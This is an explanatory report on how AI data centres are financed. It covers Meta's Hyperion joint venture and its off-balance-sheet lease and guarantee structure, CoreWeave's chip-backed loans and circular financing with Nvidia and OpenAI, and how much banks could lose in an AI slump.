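The BIS calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the tenant's obligations are much like debt but mostly don't appear on its balance sheet. It also says that banks provide funding lines to the vehicles, so they can be exposed to a project even if they don't own its bonds.

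### Hyperion's $27 billion

Meta began building Hyperion, a two-gigawatt campus in northeastern Louisiana, as its sole owner. In October 2025 it sold 80% of the project to funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion, and kept 20%. The joint venture, named Beignet, then borrowed about $27 billion in what Van Nieuwerburgh calls the largest investment-grade corporate bond sale in American history.

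If 80% of the equity was worth $2.5 billion, all of it was worth about $3.1 billion, so debt paid for about 90% of a project costing a little over $30 billion. By Van Nieuwerburgh's calculation, Meta's own debt at the end of 2025 was 25% of its capital with equity measured at book value, and 4% at market value. A 10% fall in the value of the campus would wipe out Beignet's owners, while the same percentage fall in Meta's value would barely increase the risk to its lenders.

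The $30 billion appears to pay for few chips, if any. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a data centre costs about $11 billion per gigawatt for the building and $2 billion per gigawatt for power infrastructure, or about $26 billion for a campus of this size. By the same estimates, the computing equipment to fill it would cost about $56 billion more. Beignet's lenders have thus financed the longest-lasting part of the project, leaving Meta to fund the computing equipment, which wears out in a few years.

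Beignet's debt yields 6.58%. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed the same amount in its own name for at least one percentage point less. *Data Centers*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Van Nieuwerburgh, puts the difference at 1.2 points. The extra interest, which Meta pays through higher rent, totals more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds.

Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta would agree to this because stock investors value it like a software company, and a lot of debt and buildings might make them value it like a utility. Meta's shares are worth so much that even a slight fall in their valuation would cost shareholders more than $5 billion, so the extra interest is cheap if it prevents one. But professional investors can read about Hyperion too, and it's hard to know how many of them the accounting affects. Meta also gets the right to leave early for its money.

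### Leases that can end every four years

Lenders wanted a tenant for 20 years, but Meta didn't want to commit to one site for that long while the technology was changing quickly. They compromised on five consecutive four-year leases, running from 2029, when the campus should open, to 2049, when the bonds mature. At each renewal date, Meta can give up all or part of the campus.

If it does, the venture puts that part up for sale. Meta has given a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the sale raises less than an agreed amount. Van Nieuwerburgh says the guarantee is meant to ensure that lenders are repaid even if the tenant leaves.

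Some simplified arithmetic shows how much is at stake. Suppose that Beignet repays $27 billion at 6.58% in equal yearly instalments over the 20 years of the leases, and that the guaranteed amount always matches the debt still outstanding. The instalments would be about $2.5 billion a year. If Meta left and the whole campus sold for $10 billion, it would owe the following:

| Meta leaves in | Debt outstanding | Sale price | Meta pays |
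|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | $24 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion |
| 2037 | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 2041 | $15 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 2045 | $8 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |

The real repayment schedule may differ, but any schedule of this kind leaves most of the debt outstanding at the first exit. This also means Meta's right to leave is worth least when Meta would most want to use it. If demand for AI collapsed, few buyers would want a giant data centre in Louisiana, so the sale price would be low and the guarantee would cost Meta a lot.

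### Why Meta's accounts don't show the debt

Under American accounting rules, a company adds a vehicle's debt to its own only if it controls the vehicle. Meta owns 20% of Beignet, so it can report the value of that stake and leave out Beignet's $27 billion of debt.

Meta's balance sheet also omits the rent, because a tenant records a lease only when it begins, which for Hyperion means 2029. Even then, the tenant counts only the years it has committed to, plus any renewals it is reasonably certain to make. On the simplified figures above, rent would be at least $2.8 billion a year. Meta might record four years of it, or about $11 billion, out of some $55 billion over the full 20 years.

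Under a separate test, the guarantee goes on the balance sheet only if Meta will probably have to pay. Suppose Meta sees an even chance of leaving in 2033. Renewal isn't reasonably certain, so the later rent stays off the balance sheet. Meta may well stay, so a payout on the guarantee isn't likely either, and the guarantee stays off too.

Van Nieuwerburgh objects that one of the two liabilities is certain to arise, and calls the treatment a form of regulatory arbitrage. "Certain" is slightly too strong, because Meta would owe neither if it left and the campus sold for more than the guaranteed amount (last row of the table). But the scenario that matters for financial stability is one where AI has disappointed and data centres are hard to sell, and there Meta would have to pay whether it stayed or left.

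Meta discloses the guarantee, worth up to $28 billion, in the footnotes to its accounts, according to SoftwareSeni's *What the BIS warning about AI infrastructure financing means*. That is a software company's blog post, so it is not the best authority on accounting. If the figure is right, the guarantee covers roughly all of Beignet's debt. An analyst who wanted to know how much Meta really owes could add most of that debt back. The danger is that people who rely on headline debt figures, or on software that ranks companies by them, will underestimate how much Meta has promised to pay.

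### A margin of 12 cents

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Hyperion will have $1.12 of cash for every $1.00 it owes its lenders. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, says this leaves "wafer-thin breathing room". The cash can fall by 12 cents from $1.12, or about 11%, before the venture can't make its payments in full. With instalments of $2.5 billion a year, the margin would be about $300 million.

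Lenders often accept thin margins when a highly rated company has signed a long lease. Hyperion's income is contractual rent from a single tenant, Meta, which doesn't fall when people use less AI. While a lease is running, the cash falls short only if Meta fails to pay, the campus opens late, or the campus costs the venture much more to run than planned. The same margin would be alarming for a hotel, whose income can easily drop by 11% in a bad year.

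The margin offers lenders almost no protection at the renewal dates. If Meta gave up a fifth of the campus in 2033, rent would presumably fall by about a fifth, more than the margin could absorb. Lenders would then need the sale of that fifth, topped up by Meta's guarantee, to pay off a matching share of the debt. They therefore have only Meta's guarantee against any problem with the building that is too large for the 12-cent margin to cover.

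### The same tenant in El Paso

Meta used the same design again in July 2026 for a campus in El Paso, Texas. *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that funds run by the asset manager BlackRock took 80% and that most of the cost stayed off Meta's balance sheet. Schmedders puts the final amount at roughly $12.5 billion, borrowed through a vehicle called Sopaipilla. The campus will have a capacity of nearly one gigawatt, according to *Meta Platforms (NASDAQ: META) Faces Higher Borrowing Costs* (Prior, 2026), so it has about as much debt per gigawatt as Hyperion.

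Owning both bonds spreads the risk of trouble at one site, but both bonds still depend on Meta's credit. The sites are in different states, with different majority owners and power supplies. A hurricane in Louisiana would do no damage in El Paso. But when the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for both vehicles, a change that did not depend on a problem at either site.

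A negative outlook means that a downgrade may follow. S&P had rated Beignet's debt A+, one notch below Meta, and the debt would have to fall six notches to lose its investment-grade rating. The episode shows that S&P regards about $40 billion of bonds, from two separate vehicles, as depending on the credit of one company.

Schmedders argues that losses could spread through this link without any default. If Meta cut its spending plans, investors might mark down its shares, its own bonds and the bonds of both vehicles together, and lenders might then refuse to finance the next project. The argument seems right about prices, but whether the harm would go beyond short-lived losses for bond investors depends on how many of them had borrowed to buy the bonds or could be forced to sell.

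Shares in data-centre property companies show a similar pattern. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that their beta, which measures how much a share tends to move when the whole stock market moves by 1%, has risen from about 0.5 to about 1. Investors used to buy data centres partly because rent is steadier than profits, but these shares now expose them to the stock market about as much as an average share does.

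### Pimco buys and sells

Pimco, one of the world's largest bond investors, bought about $18 billion, or two-thirds, of the Hyperion debt. As the anchor investor, it committed early to a large share of the deal and in return paid well below the official offer price. These details come from 杨's *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

The Hyperion bonds soon rose to more than 110 cents on the dollar. Pimco sold about $3 billion of them above face value within six to eight months, and by late October 2026 regulatory filings showed that it had cut its position by about half. In April it had bought roughly $10 billion of debt for an Oracle data centre in Michigan, and it had cut that position by about half too. The Oracle bonds were issued at 98.7 cents and were trading at about 88 by late October. The Hyperion bonds had also fallen recently.

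Pimco's selling is weak evidence that it was worried about the borrowers, because an investor that buys at a discount and sees the price rise above 110 has a good reason to sell even if it thinks the borrower is sound. Pimco was still one of the largest holders of both bonds. It became more selective, turning down an $11 billion junk bond from the Japanese investment company SoftBank and a loan for Oracle's project in New Mexico, but it also took $4 billion of a large SpaceX financing.

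Systemic risk depends more on who bought the bonds that Pimco sold. Those buyers paid higher prices, so they lack the safety margin that Pimco got from its discount. Van Nieuwerburgh says little is known about who bears the risk in these deals. Some of it has probably gone to insurers and pension funds, which favor long bonds with good ratings.

### What the $4 trillion counts

The Bank of England has tried to count promises like Meta's along with ordinary debt, and estimates potential hyperscaler exposure at just over $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes, that total includes debt already issued, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, which are presumably promises to provide money if a project runs short. EconoTimes gives no amount for each, but figures from other sources offer a rough idea of their size.

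| Kind of obligation | What the company has promised | A figure for scale |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | To repay money it has borrowed | Over $800 billion by the end of 2026 for the seven largest AI firms, as forecast by Barr of the Fed |
| Leases | To pay rent | About $970 billion in early 2026, as counted by Moody's |
| Purchase commitments | To buy equipment, power or services | $924 billion at Alphabet alone in September 2026 |
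| Guarantees | To cover somebody else's shortfall | Up to $28 billion for Hyperion |

The first three figures total about $2.7 trillion, though this sum is rough because they cover different companies at different dates. The other hyperscalers' purchase commitments could plausibly account for much of the remaining $1.3 trillion. If so, bonds and loans are a fairly small part of the total.

The $4 trillion measures what the hyperscalers might have to pay, and EconoTimes notes that it is not a tally of losses. Someone who signs a ten-year lease on a flat at $2,000 a month has promised to pay $240,000, but they haven't lost that money, because they get a flat to live in. Similarly, most of the hyperscalers' promised payments will buy chips, electricity and buildings. They lose money only to the extent that these turn out to be worth less than they cost.

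If the Bank counts guarantees at their maximum value, it exaggerates the total further. In the 2033 example above, the guarantee would cover $24 billion of debt but cost Meta $14 billion, or nothing if Meta stayed. An estimate that included both the full 20 years of rent and the full guarantee would also count the same debt twice, because each is a way of repaying the same bonds and Meta would never have to pay both in full.

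Creditors' losses would be smaller still, because creditors lose money only if a hyperscaler cannot pay, and even then they would normally recover some of it. Losses would reach $4 trillion only if all six companies defaulted on all their obligations and creditors recovered nothing.

The estimate is more useful for judging how quickly the hyperscalers could cut back. A company that has paid for its data centres out of profits can stop building when demand disappoints, but one that has signed leases and purchase contracts has to keep paying or persuade its landlords and suppliers to release it and take the loss themselves. The Bank of England worries about complex and opaque financing partly because outsiders can't easily tell who would bear such losses.

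### The case for these deals

The best argument for deals like Hyperion is that they match long-lived assets with long-lived debt. Developers have traditionally built with short loans and hoped to refinance them later, which goes badly when many loans come due while lenders are nervous. *Where Are They Now?* (2026), an article in the property investors' journal PREA Quarterly, calls this the "maturity wall" and says that bonds like Hyperion's have pushed it back. Beignet repays its debt gradually until 2049, so it doesn't need to find new lenders every few years, and its lenders can't demand early repayment just because they have become anxious about AI. The vehicle itself, at least, doesn't rely on the short-term funding that did so much damage in 2008.

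The bonds' term matches the building's life only if the building stays useful until 2049. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a rack of ordinary servers used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a modern AI rack can draw 80 to 120 or more and needs liquid cooling. Many older data centres can't support such racks, and another change of this size could make today's buildings obsolete well before their bonds mature.

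Hyperscalers are also about the best tenants a landlord can have. In the optimistic view summarized by Markus' Academy, vacancy rates are at record lows, rents are rising at record rates, and nobody is building these sites without knowing who will occupy them. This differs from the telecom boom, when companies laid fibre-optic cable in the hope that customers would come. But a signed lease only shows that the tenant expects to need the space, and Meta could be wrong about how much computing power it will need in 2035.

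The deals spread risk among investors who chose to take it and who earn more than they would on Meta's own bonds. I think defenders of the deals sometimes make inconsistent claims about this.

Meta still bears most of the risk as long as its guarantee is sound. If the guarantee fails, the lenders are heavily exposed to a building with one tenant and very little equity to absorb losses before they do. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that moving risk around does not reduce the total.

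Most of the risk is still with Meta, which is probably good for the financial system because Meta can afford a $14 billion payment far more easily than Beignet can. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to say that the sector poses a systemic risk like that of past credit booms.

A creditworthy tenant can't make up for a weak developer, however. CleanSpark, a lower-rated company developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors big concessions to raise money in September 2026, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. Meta would be the tenant, as at Hyperion, but lenders also had to trust CleanSpark to finish the building.

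## Loans to smaller cloud companies, chips as collateral and circular financing

Neoclouds borrow mostly to buy servers, whereas Hyperion's lenders paid for a building and left Meta to buy the servers. Because a neocloud has little other business to fall back on, it offers lenders a claim on its chips and on its contracts with the customers who rent them.

CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, is the easiest neocloud to study because it went public in March 2025 and publishes its accounts. Its debt was about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), more than double the $21.4 billion it owed at the end of 2025.

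### Borrowing against a contract

Much of CoreWeave's borrowing takes the form of delayed-draw term loans, in which lenders commit a maximum sum and the borrower takes it in stages. From the description in CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for 2025, these loans work roughly as follows:

1. A customer signs a contract for computing capacity, generally for one to six years. The contract is usually "take-or-pay", which means the customer pays whether or not it uses the chips. Customers often pay part of the price in advance.
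2. CoreWeave puts the contract and the servers into a subsidiary. This is a special-purpose vehicle, but unlike Beignet's debt, the subsidiary's debt appears in the parent company's accounts.
3. The subsidiary draws on the loan as it buys servers. Lenders advance only part of the purchase price.
4. The customer's payments cover monthly or quarterly repayments, and CoreWeave keeps what is left over.

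If the subsidiary defaults, its lenders can take over the servers and the contract. CoreWeave had guaranteed all the loans outstanding at the end of 2025, so the lenders on those loans could also claim against CoreWeave itself. An $8.5 billion loan that CoreWeave announced in March 2026 is non-recourse, so its lenders can claim only against the subsidiary. Moody's still rated it A3, the first investment-grade rating for a loan of this type. The rating presumably reflects the customer's finances more than CoreWeave's.

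CoreWeave paid an effective rate of 15% on its 2023 loan, 10% on its 2024 loan and 9% on those it arranged in 2025. Converge Digest put the fixed rate on the March 2026 loan at about 5.9%. The lower rates have not eased CoreWeave's interest burden much because it has borrowed so much more. Interest equaled 24% of revenue in 2025 and 23% in the third quarter of 2026, when it totaled $846 million, about four times the company's operating income.

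That last comparison makes CoreWeave look weaker than it is, because its operating income is low partly due to depreciation, which was $2.4 billion in 2025 and used no cash. But CoreWeave also has to repay principal, and at the end of 2025 it had $6.7 billion of debt due within a year, more than its 2025 revenue. To meet those payments it has to keep growing or keep borrowing, and it has done both.

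Microsoft supplied about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and no other customer reached 10%. CoreWeave expects OpenAI and Meta to become large customers too, which would make it less dependent on Microsoft. But some of its income would then come from OpenAI, which loses money, instead of Microsoft, one of the world's safest companies.

### A five-year loan on three-year contracts

CoreWeave's earlier delayed-draw loans relied on customer contracts that lasted at least as long as the debt, so lenders had to judge whether the customers would pay, but not what the chips would earn afterwards. In August 2026 the company closed a $2.6 billion loan that matures in about five years but is backed by contracts averaging about three years. CoreWeave (2026) presented the 24-month gap as evidence of lenders' confidence in Nvidia's chips, but acknowledged that lenders were taking on renewal risk, the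 risk that nobody will pay enough for the chips once the contracts end.

If CoreWeave repaid this loan in equal instalments, 40% of it, or about $1 billion, would still be outstanding when the average contract ran out. The company would then have to renew the contracts or find new customers for three-year-old chips. A faster repayment schedule would leave less outstanding at that point.

CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan has an interest rate 5.5 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans, while the March loan's rate was 2.25 points above it. The extra 3.25 points come to about $85 million a year. TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) links the financing to a shift in how lenders assess the company.

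Renewal risk probably explains only part of this. In May, CoreWeave (2026) closed a $3.1 billion loan whose contracts lasted until maturity. That loan received the same junk ratings as the August loan, Ba2 from Moody's and BB+ from Fitch, so weaker customers may account for much of the difference from March. Shorter contracts also tend to have higher prices, which lets CoreWeave collect more money while the chips are new.

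The mismatch between CoreWeave's rent commitments and its customer contracts is much larger. One lease it had signed by the end of 2025 commits it to pay between $13.5 billion and $14.4 billion over 16 years, while its customer contracts at the time averaged about five years.

### What a used chip is worth

A lender who seizes chips can rent them out or sell them. The sale price depends on the rent a buyer expects to collect, minus the cost of electricity and space, so resale prices swing more than rents. Suppose a server brings in $30 a year and costs $10 to run, which leaves $20. If the rent falls by a third, to $20, only $10 is left, and the server loses about half its value.

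Suppose a lender advances $80 against $100 of new chips, the borrower repays $16 of principal a year for five years, and the chips lose 35% of their remaining value each year. The 35% rate is an assumption chosen to show the effect of rapid ageing. The last column shows the chips' book value if their owner spreads the cost evenly over six years.

| End of year | Loan outstanding | Resale value of chips | Value in the accounts |
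|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $64 | $65 | $83 |
| 2 | $48 | $42 | $67 |
| 3 | $32 | $27 | $50 |
| 4 | $16 | $18 | $33 |
| 5 | $0 | $12 | $17 |

The loan exceeds the value of the collateral by about $6 after year two and about $5 after year three. The chips would cover the loan throughout if they lost less than about 31% of their value a year. If they lost 50% a year, the lender would be $23 short after two years.

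The lender loses money only if the customer stops paying and the chips then sell for less than the debt. The two are likely to happen together, because a slump in demand for AI would weaken both the customers and the market for used chips.

CoreWeave uses the six-year schedule in the last column. It raised the assumed life of its computing equipment from five years to six in 2023, citing improvements in hardware, software and data-centre design. CoreWeave owned $20.9 billion of technology equipment at the end of 2025. Annual depreciation on that equipment is about $3.5 billion over six years and $5.2 billion over four, a difference in reported profit larger than the company's net loss for 2025. The schedule doesn't change how much cash CoreWeave has, so the dispute over it matters to lenders mainly because it concerns how long chips can be rented out at good prices.

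Van Nieuwerburgh compares chip-backed loans with aircraft leasing, an established business in which lenders rely on the value of equipment. He thinks the comparison is imperfect because AI hardware has a shorter economic life and changes in AI model design can make it obsolete. Working chips can also become uneconomic. If a data centre can't get more electricity, its owner may do better to replace them with new ones that do more computing per watt.

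The rental market in 2026 supports the longer estimate. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said in August that prices for Nvidia's newest chips were "setting new highs" and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago (Fortune, 2026). If a chip's rent never fell over six years of use, its value would decline roughly in line with CoreWeave's accounts, and the lender in the table would be covered every year.

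Intrator has an obvious interest in making this argument, but CoreWeave's revenue growth makes it believable. The harder problem is that today's rents reflect a shortage that the industry is spending heavily to end. Three-year contracts for chips bought in 2026 will come up for renewal in 2029 or later, when those chips will compete with everything built in the meantime.

### Nvidia, CoreWeave and OpenAI

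In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then buys from the supplier. The dealings between Nvidia, CoreWeave and OpenAI in 2025 show how this can work:

- Nvidia sold chips to CoreWeave and also owned some of its shares.
- In March, OpenAI agreed to pay CoreWeave up to $11.9 billion for computing capacity through October 2030.
- In July, CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan for equipment to serve OpenAI under a long-term agreement, according to a release from CoreWeave. Since the company runs on Nvidia's chips, a good part of this money would have ended up as Nvidia's revenue.
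- In September, Nvidia promised to buy any capacity that CoreWeave could not sell.

Outside lenders supplied the $2.6 billion, so Nvidia was not simply paying itself. But a supplier's small investment in a customer can still lead to much larger sales. If loans cover 80% of the cost of chips, a $20 equity investment by the chipmaker would bring it $100 of sales, with lenders paying for the other $80.

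The same forecast of demand then supports several balance sheets. Suppose an AI lab expects enough revenue to sign a $10 billion contract with a cloud company. The cloud company reports $10 billion of future revenue, borrows $4 billion against it and buys $5 billion of chips. The chipmaker reports $5 billion of sales, and the value of its stake in the cloud company rises. The lender records a sound $4 billion loan. All of these entries can follow accounting rules, yet each depends on the lab's forecast. An investor who owns shares in the lab and the chipmaker, as well as part of the loan, therefore has three holdings that depend on much the same forecast.

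Bond investors saw signs of this in the autumn of 2026. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told 金融界 that the market's reaction confirmed that these debts were highly correlated and relied on the same collateral.

OpenAI is the weak point in the 2025 deal, because a take-or-pay contract guarantees revenue only if the customer can pay. In a filing quoted by the wiki *Primary documents*, CoreWeave used OpenAI as its example when it warned that private customers may carry a higher risk of insolvency. OpenAI added an order of up to $6.5 billion in September 2025. That order and the March agreement are together worth up to $18.4 billion, about 30% of CoreWeave's total contracted revenue at the end of that year.

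Van Nieuwerburgh points out that OpenAI has no public credit rating and couldn't support large-scale infrastructure borrowing by itself. It has usually rented computing power from hyperscalers, whose credit reassures lenders. When OpenAI signs directly with a neocloud, lenders don't have that reassurance. In the autumn, confusion over OpenAI's revenue forecasts added to their worries about AI debt.

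The BIS warned in its June 2026 annual report that the terms of such arrangements are usually poorly disclosed, "with risks of the same asset being pledged multiple times", according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). Two lenders could each believe they have first claim on the same servers, and at least one may learn only after a default that it does not.

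CoreWeave's filings offer some reassurance on this point. Each delayed-draw loan gives its lenders a first claim on the assets of a particular subsidiary, so two of these loans should not share the same servers. But the lenders also rely on the parent company, which had guaranteed $9.7 billion of such loans by the end of 2025 and also owed money on its own bonds. It could not have paid all of these creditors at once.

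### What Nvidia's promise is worth

Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity runs until April 13, 2032 and had an initial value of $6.3 billion, as Varghese (2025) reported for Reuters. Schmedders counts it as a safeguard for CoreWeave's lenders, and it helps with the renewal problem because it outlasts the August 2026 loan.

Nvidia's promise is small compared with CoreWeave's debts, however. If $6.3 billion is the most Nvidia has to spend, the promise is worth a little under $1 billion a year, while CoreWeave's interest alone is currently about $3.4 billion a year.

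The promise also requires CoreWeave to meet delivery and service requirements, and Nvidia can end the agreement on 30 days' notice after a breach, or if CoreWeave enters insolvency proceedings that are not resolved within 90 days, according to Converge Digest. Lenders therefore have some protection if CoreWeave is healthy but short of customers, but they could lose it if CoreWeave fails, which is when they would want to rent out the chips themselves.

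A slump deep enough to leave CoreWeave with many idle chips would also hurt Nvidia, whose sales depend on demand for new chips. Nvidia could probably still afford $1 billion a year, but its promise would be much less reliable if it had made many similar ones and they all came due together. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a plan with Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield to mobilize $500 billion for AI infrastructure. If Nvidia guarantees much of that sum, a fall in demand could cut its income and trigger those guarantees in the same year.

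Tucker Roberts of Citadel Securities expects chipmakers and hyperscalers to carry a growing share of neoclouds' risk, partly through guarantees and long contracts, and partly through investors' belief that a big company would rescue a troubled project even if it had no obligation to.

### Money gets dearer in late 2026

CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, told analysts in November that the company did not intend to sell more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027 at current yields. It planned instead to take out a loan backed by customer contracts, with a yield of 7% to 7.5% discussed in early talks. Dina notes that this is about half the yield on its junk bonds, which implies that the bonds yield roughly 14% to 15%. CoreWeave had sold similar bonds at 9% to 9.25% in 2025.

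The gap between the two kinds of debt exists because each contract-backed loan gives its lenders first claim on a group of servers and a customer's payments, while holders of the parent's bonds can claim only what remains. CoreWeave uses secured loans because they are cheap, but the more it relies on them, the less is left to back its unsecured bonds.

CoreWeave could still raise money. During the third quarter it sold about $4.2 billion of convertible notes, which are bonds that investors can exchange for shares, and it expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the following three months. Smaller companies had a harder time. Volta's loan carried an interest rate of more than 11%, and 金融界 reported setbacks to share offerings, some of them only proposed, by Elice, Firmus Grid and Nscale. A failed share sale can stop a project even when banks and other lenders are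 willing to lend, because lenders want someone else to provide the first $20 of every $100.

Elon Musk warned that hundreds of neoclouds could fail as new financing became unavailable. Musk runs SpaceX, which competes with neoclouds for chips and loans, and 金融界's survey of the market in late October described expensive and delayed financings but no defaults. It may be too early for defaults, because a company with cash and customers who have paid in advance can survive for some time after lenders stop lending to it, though it may have to stop growing.

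Even so, some experienced lenders had become wary. Armen Panossian, co-chief executive of Oaktree Capital, said the firm was "very, very cautious" about the structure and quality of data-centre deals.

### Firm contracts and full data centres

Defenders of neoclouds can point to the companies' customer contracts. Customer commitments accounted for 98% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and at the end of September 2026 it had a backlog of $132.5 billion, nearly three times its debt. Customers generally have no right to a refund just because they need fewer chips than they expected, so CoreWeave's income is much steadier than that of a company renting out chips by the hour.

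But a backlog is future revenue, and CoreWeave must spend heavily to earn it. It expected to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026. If a data centre opens late, its income is delayed too, as happened to CoreWeave in November 2025 when an outside developer fell behind schedule. The refund rules also have exceptions for a serious breach by CoreWeave and for its insolvency, so customers who had paid billions in advance could ask for their money back just as lenders were trying to recover theirs.

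The chips are in heavy use, and CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168% in a year to $3.66 billion. High use is good evidence that customers want computing power at today's prices, but weaker evidence that they can pay for it out of their own earnings, because an AI lab can use investors' money to keep every chip running.

Vendor finance, in which a supplier helps its customers pay, is also an ordinary practice. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and equipment makers had about $3.8 billion of financing outstanding to CoreWeave at the end of 2025, mostly for one to three years. A supplier often makes a good lender because it knows what the equipment is worth and can resell it. But carmakers lend to many households, whose incomes come from different industries, while a chipmaker that finances neoclouds has a few large borrowers that all need AI to be profitable. If AI isn't profitable,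 the chipmaker will also have trouble reselling the chips.

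## What banks stand to lose

Banks lend at almost every stage of a data centre's life, but a developer's own money, a fund's investors or a hyperscaler's guarantee usually absorbs losses before the banks do. A slump could still hurt banks by using up that protection on many loans at once, and by making them lend money they had already promised.

### How each kind of exposure turns into a loss

With a construction loan, the developer normally spends its own money first, and the bank then pays out in stages as the work goes on. Suppose a data centre will cost $100 million, with $20 million from the developer and $80 million from the bank, and the tenant pulls out when the project has cost $50 million. The bank has lent $30 million by then. If the unfinished building sells for $25 million, the developer loses everything it put in and the bank loses $5 million. The bank could instead lend the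 other $50 million to finish the building and look for a new tenant. That may well be the better choice, but it puts more of the bank's money at risk.

The bank that arranges a large loan often commits to all of it before finding other lenders to share it. Until it finds them, it bears the risk that the loan's price will fall. If buyers will pay only 90 cents on the dollar, a bank with $1 billion to sell can take a $100 million loss or keep the loan and have less room for new ones. The money the developer has put into the project protects the bank against a default, but only the bank's fees, and perhaps a right to raise the interest rate, protect it against a fall in price.

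Some construction lenders count on bond sales for repayment. A group of banks led by Morgan Stanley has $15 billion of debt tied to a Google-backed campus in Hubbard, Texas, which Anthropic will rent. The banks plan to refinance the debt with bonds as soon as the developer has drawn the loans, according to *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish report on banks' efforts to shed AI debt. If investors become unwilling to buy the bonds before then, the banks will have to wait longer for their money.

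An undrawn credit line is a bank's promise to lend up to an agreed amount when the borrower asks. Borrowers tend to ask when they can't raise money elsewhere, so the bank often lends just as the borrower becomes riskier. The contract may let the bank refuse a borrower who has already broken its terms, but a borrower who expects trouble can draw the money beforehand. The borrower's shareholders and any creditors who rank below the bank take losses before it does.

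Banks also lend to private credit funds. Suppose a fund buys $100 million of loans with $60 million from its investors and $40 million from a bank. If the loans lose 20% of their value, the investors lose a third of their money. The bank loses money only if the loans lose more than 60%. The bank can also demand repayment if the value of the fund's assets falls too far, which protects the bank but may force the fund to sell them.

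Losses on derivatives are harder to estimate. A data-centre owner that swaps a floating interest rate for a fixed one usually does so with a bank, which loses money only if the owner defaults while the swap has value to the bank. For example, an owner might pay a fixed 5% on a ten-year, $1 billion swap. If market rates fell to 4%, the owner would be paying $10 million a year more than a new customer, making the contract worth about $81 million to the bank. That is the most the bank would lose if the owner defaulted then, before counting any collateral. A collapse in AI investment could lower interest rates and bankrupt data-centre owners at the same time.

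Loans to power companies expose banks less directly. A utility that loses its data-centre customers can still charge households and factories, and its regulator may let it recover some of the cost of an unneeded power station from them. Those customers and the utility's shareholders then lose money before its banks do. An independent generator with a single data-centre contract has nobody else to charge, so a loan to it is riskier. The risk of a loan to a data-centre developer's parent company is between these two, because income from all the developer's sites can help repay it, but a general slump would hit all of them.

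### How much banks have lent

The broadest US figure covers far more than AI. At the end of 2025, US banks had committed $2.6 trillion in loans and credit lines to other financial firms, according to *Leverage in the Financial Sector*, a chapter of a Federal Reserve stability report. About a quarter of this, $650 billion, was for private equity, private credit and similar funds. Commitments to those funds had grown 17% in a year, compared with 14% for all commitments to financial firms.

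The Fed doesn't report AI exposure separately, but it can be roughly estimated. Aldasoro and colleagues put AI companies' share of private credit funds' lending at close to 8%. If banks' commitments to the funds were divided the same way, about $52 billion would support AI, or less than 0.2% of the $29 trillion in assets at US banks and credit unions. The true figure could easily be half or double that, because funds that lend to AI companies may borrow more or less than others. The estimate also excludes banks' direct lending to AI projects.

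Direct lending is concentrated in a few very large deals. S&P Global (2026) found that the average loan commitment on American data-centre property in 2025 was $1.2 billion, while the median was $40 million. It infers that the banks working on the biggest deals are getting a disproportionate share of the business. These banks usually syndicate large loans, dividing them among many lenders, so the size of a loan is a poor guide to how much any one bank keeps.

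Individual deals also give some idea of the role of Japanese and British banks. Japan's Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation (SMBC) and MUFG helped lead an $18 billion loan for an Oracle project in New Mexico, and MUFG worked with JPMorgan to sell parts of a $38 billion package for sites in Texas and Wisconsin. Britain's HSBC had at least $300 million in loans to Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

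### Loans that banks struggled to sell

JPMorgan and MUFG spent months trying to spread the $38 billion package more widely, and some banks reportedly tried to sell their parts at a discount to non-bank buyers, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*. The banks were left with more of the debt than they wanted because many potential buyers already had as much Oracle debt as they could take, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in eMarketer's *AI data centers prove a catch-22 for banks*.

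In Briefly's *Oracle and OpenAI's data center buildout requires billions in debt*, a person familiar with the sale said that both projects had all the money they needed and that the sale had been successful overall, with interest slowing only at the end of a very large offering. But the person acknowledged that banks and other investors had become wary of Oracle.

The New Mexico loan went worse. About 20 banks provided it in late 2025, and the four lead banks (SMBC, MUFG, BNP Paribas and Goldman Sachs) planned to sell it on (Bloomberg, *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico*, 2025). By September 2026 the sale had stalled, according to 高's *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, which draws on the Financial Times. Banks were quoting prices of 89 to 91 cents on the dollar and holding more Oracle-related debt than they had intended. S&P had cut Oracle's rating to one notch above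 junk in July, and in September Oracle sought to delay its payments on the project.

At those prices the loan had lost $1.6 billion to $2 billion in value. Split equally among 20 banks, the loss would be $80 million to $100 million each. A large international bank can absorb that without much trouble, although the leading banks probably hold more than an equal share. Such loans usually carry a floating rate, so the general rise in interest rates doesn't explain the discount. Buyers were worried about the project, about Oracle, or about how much Oracle debt they already had.

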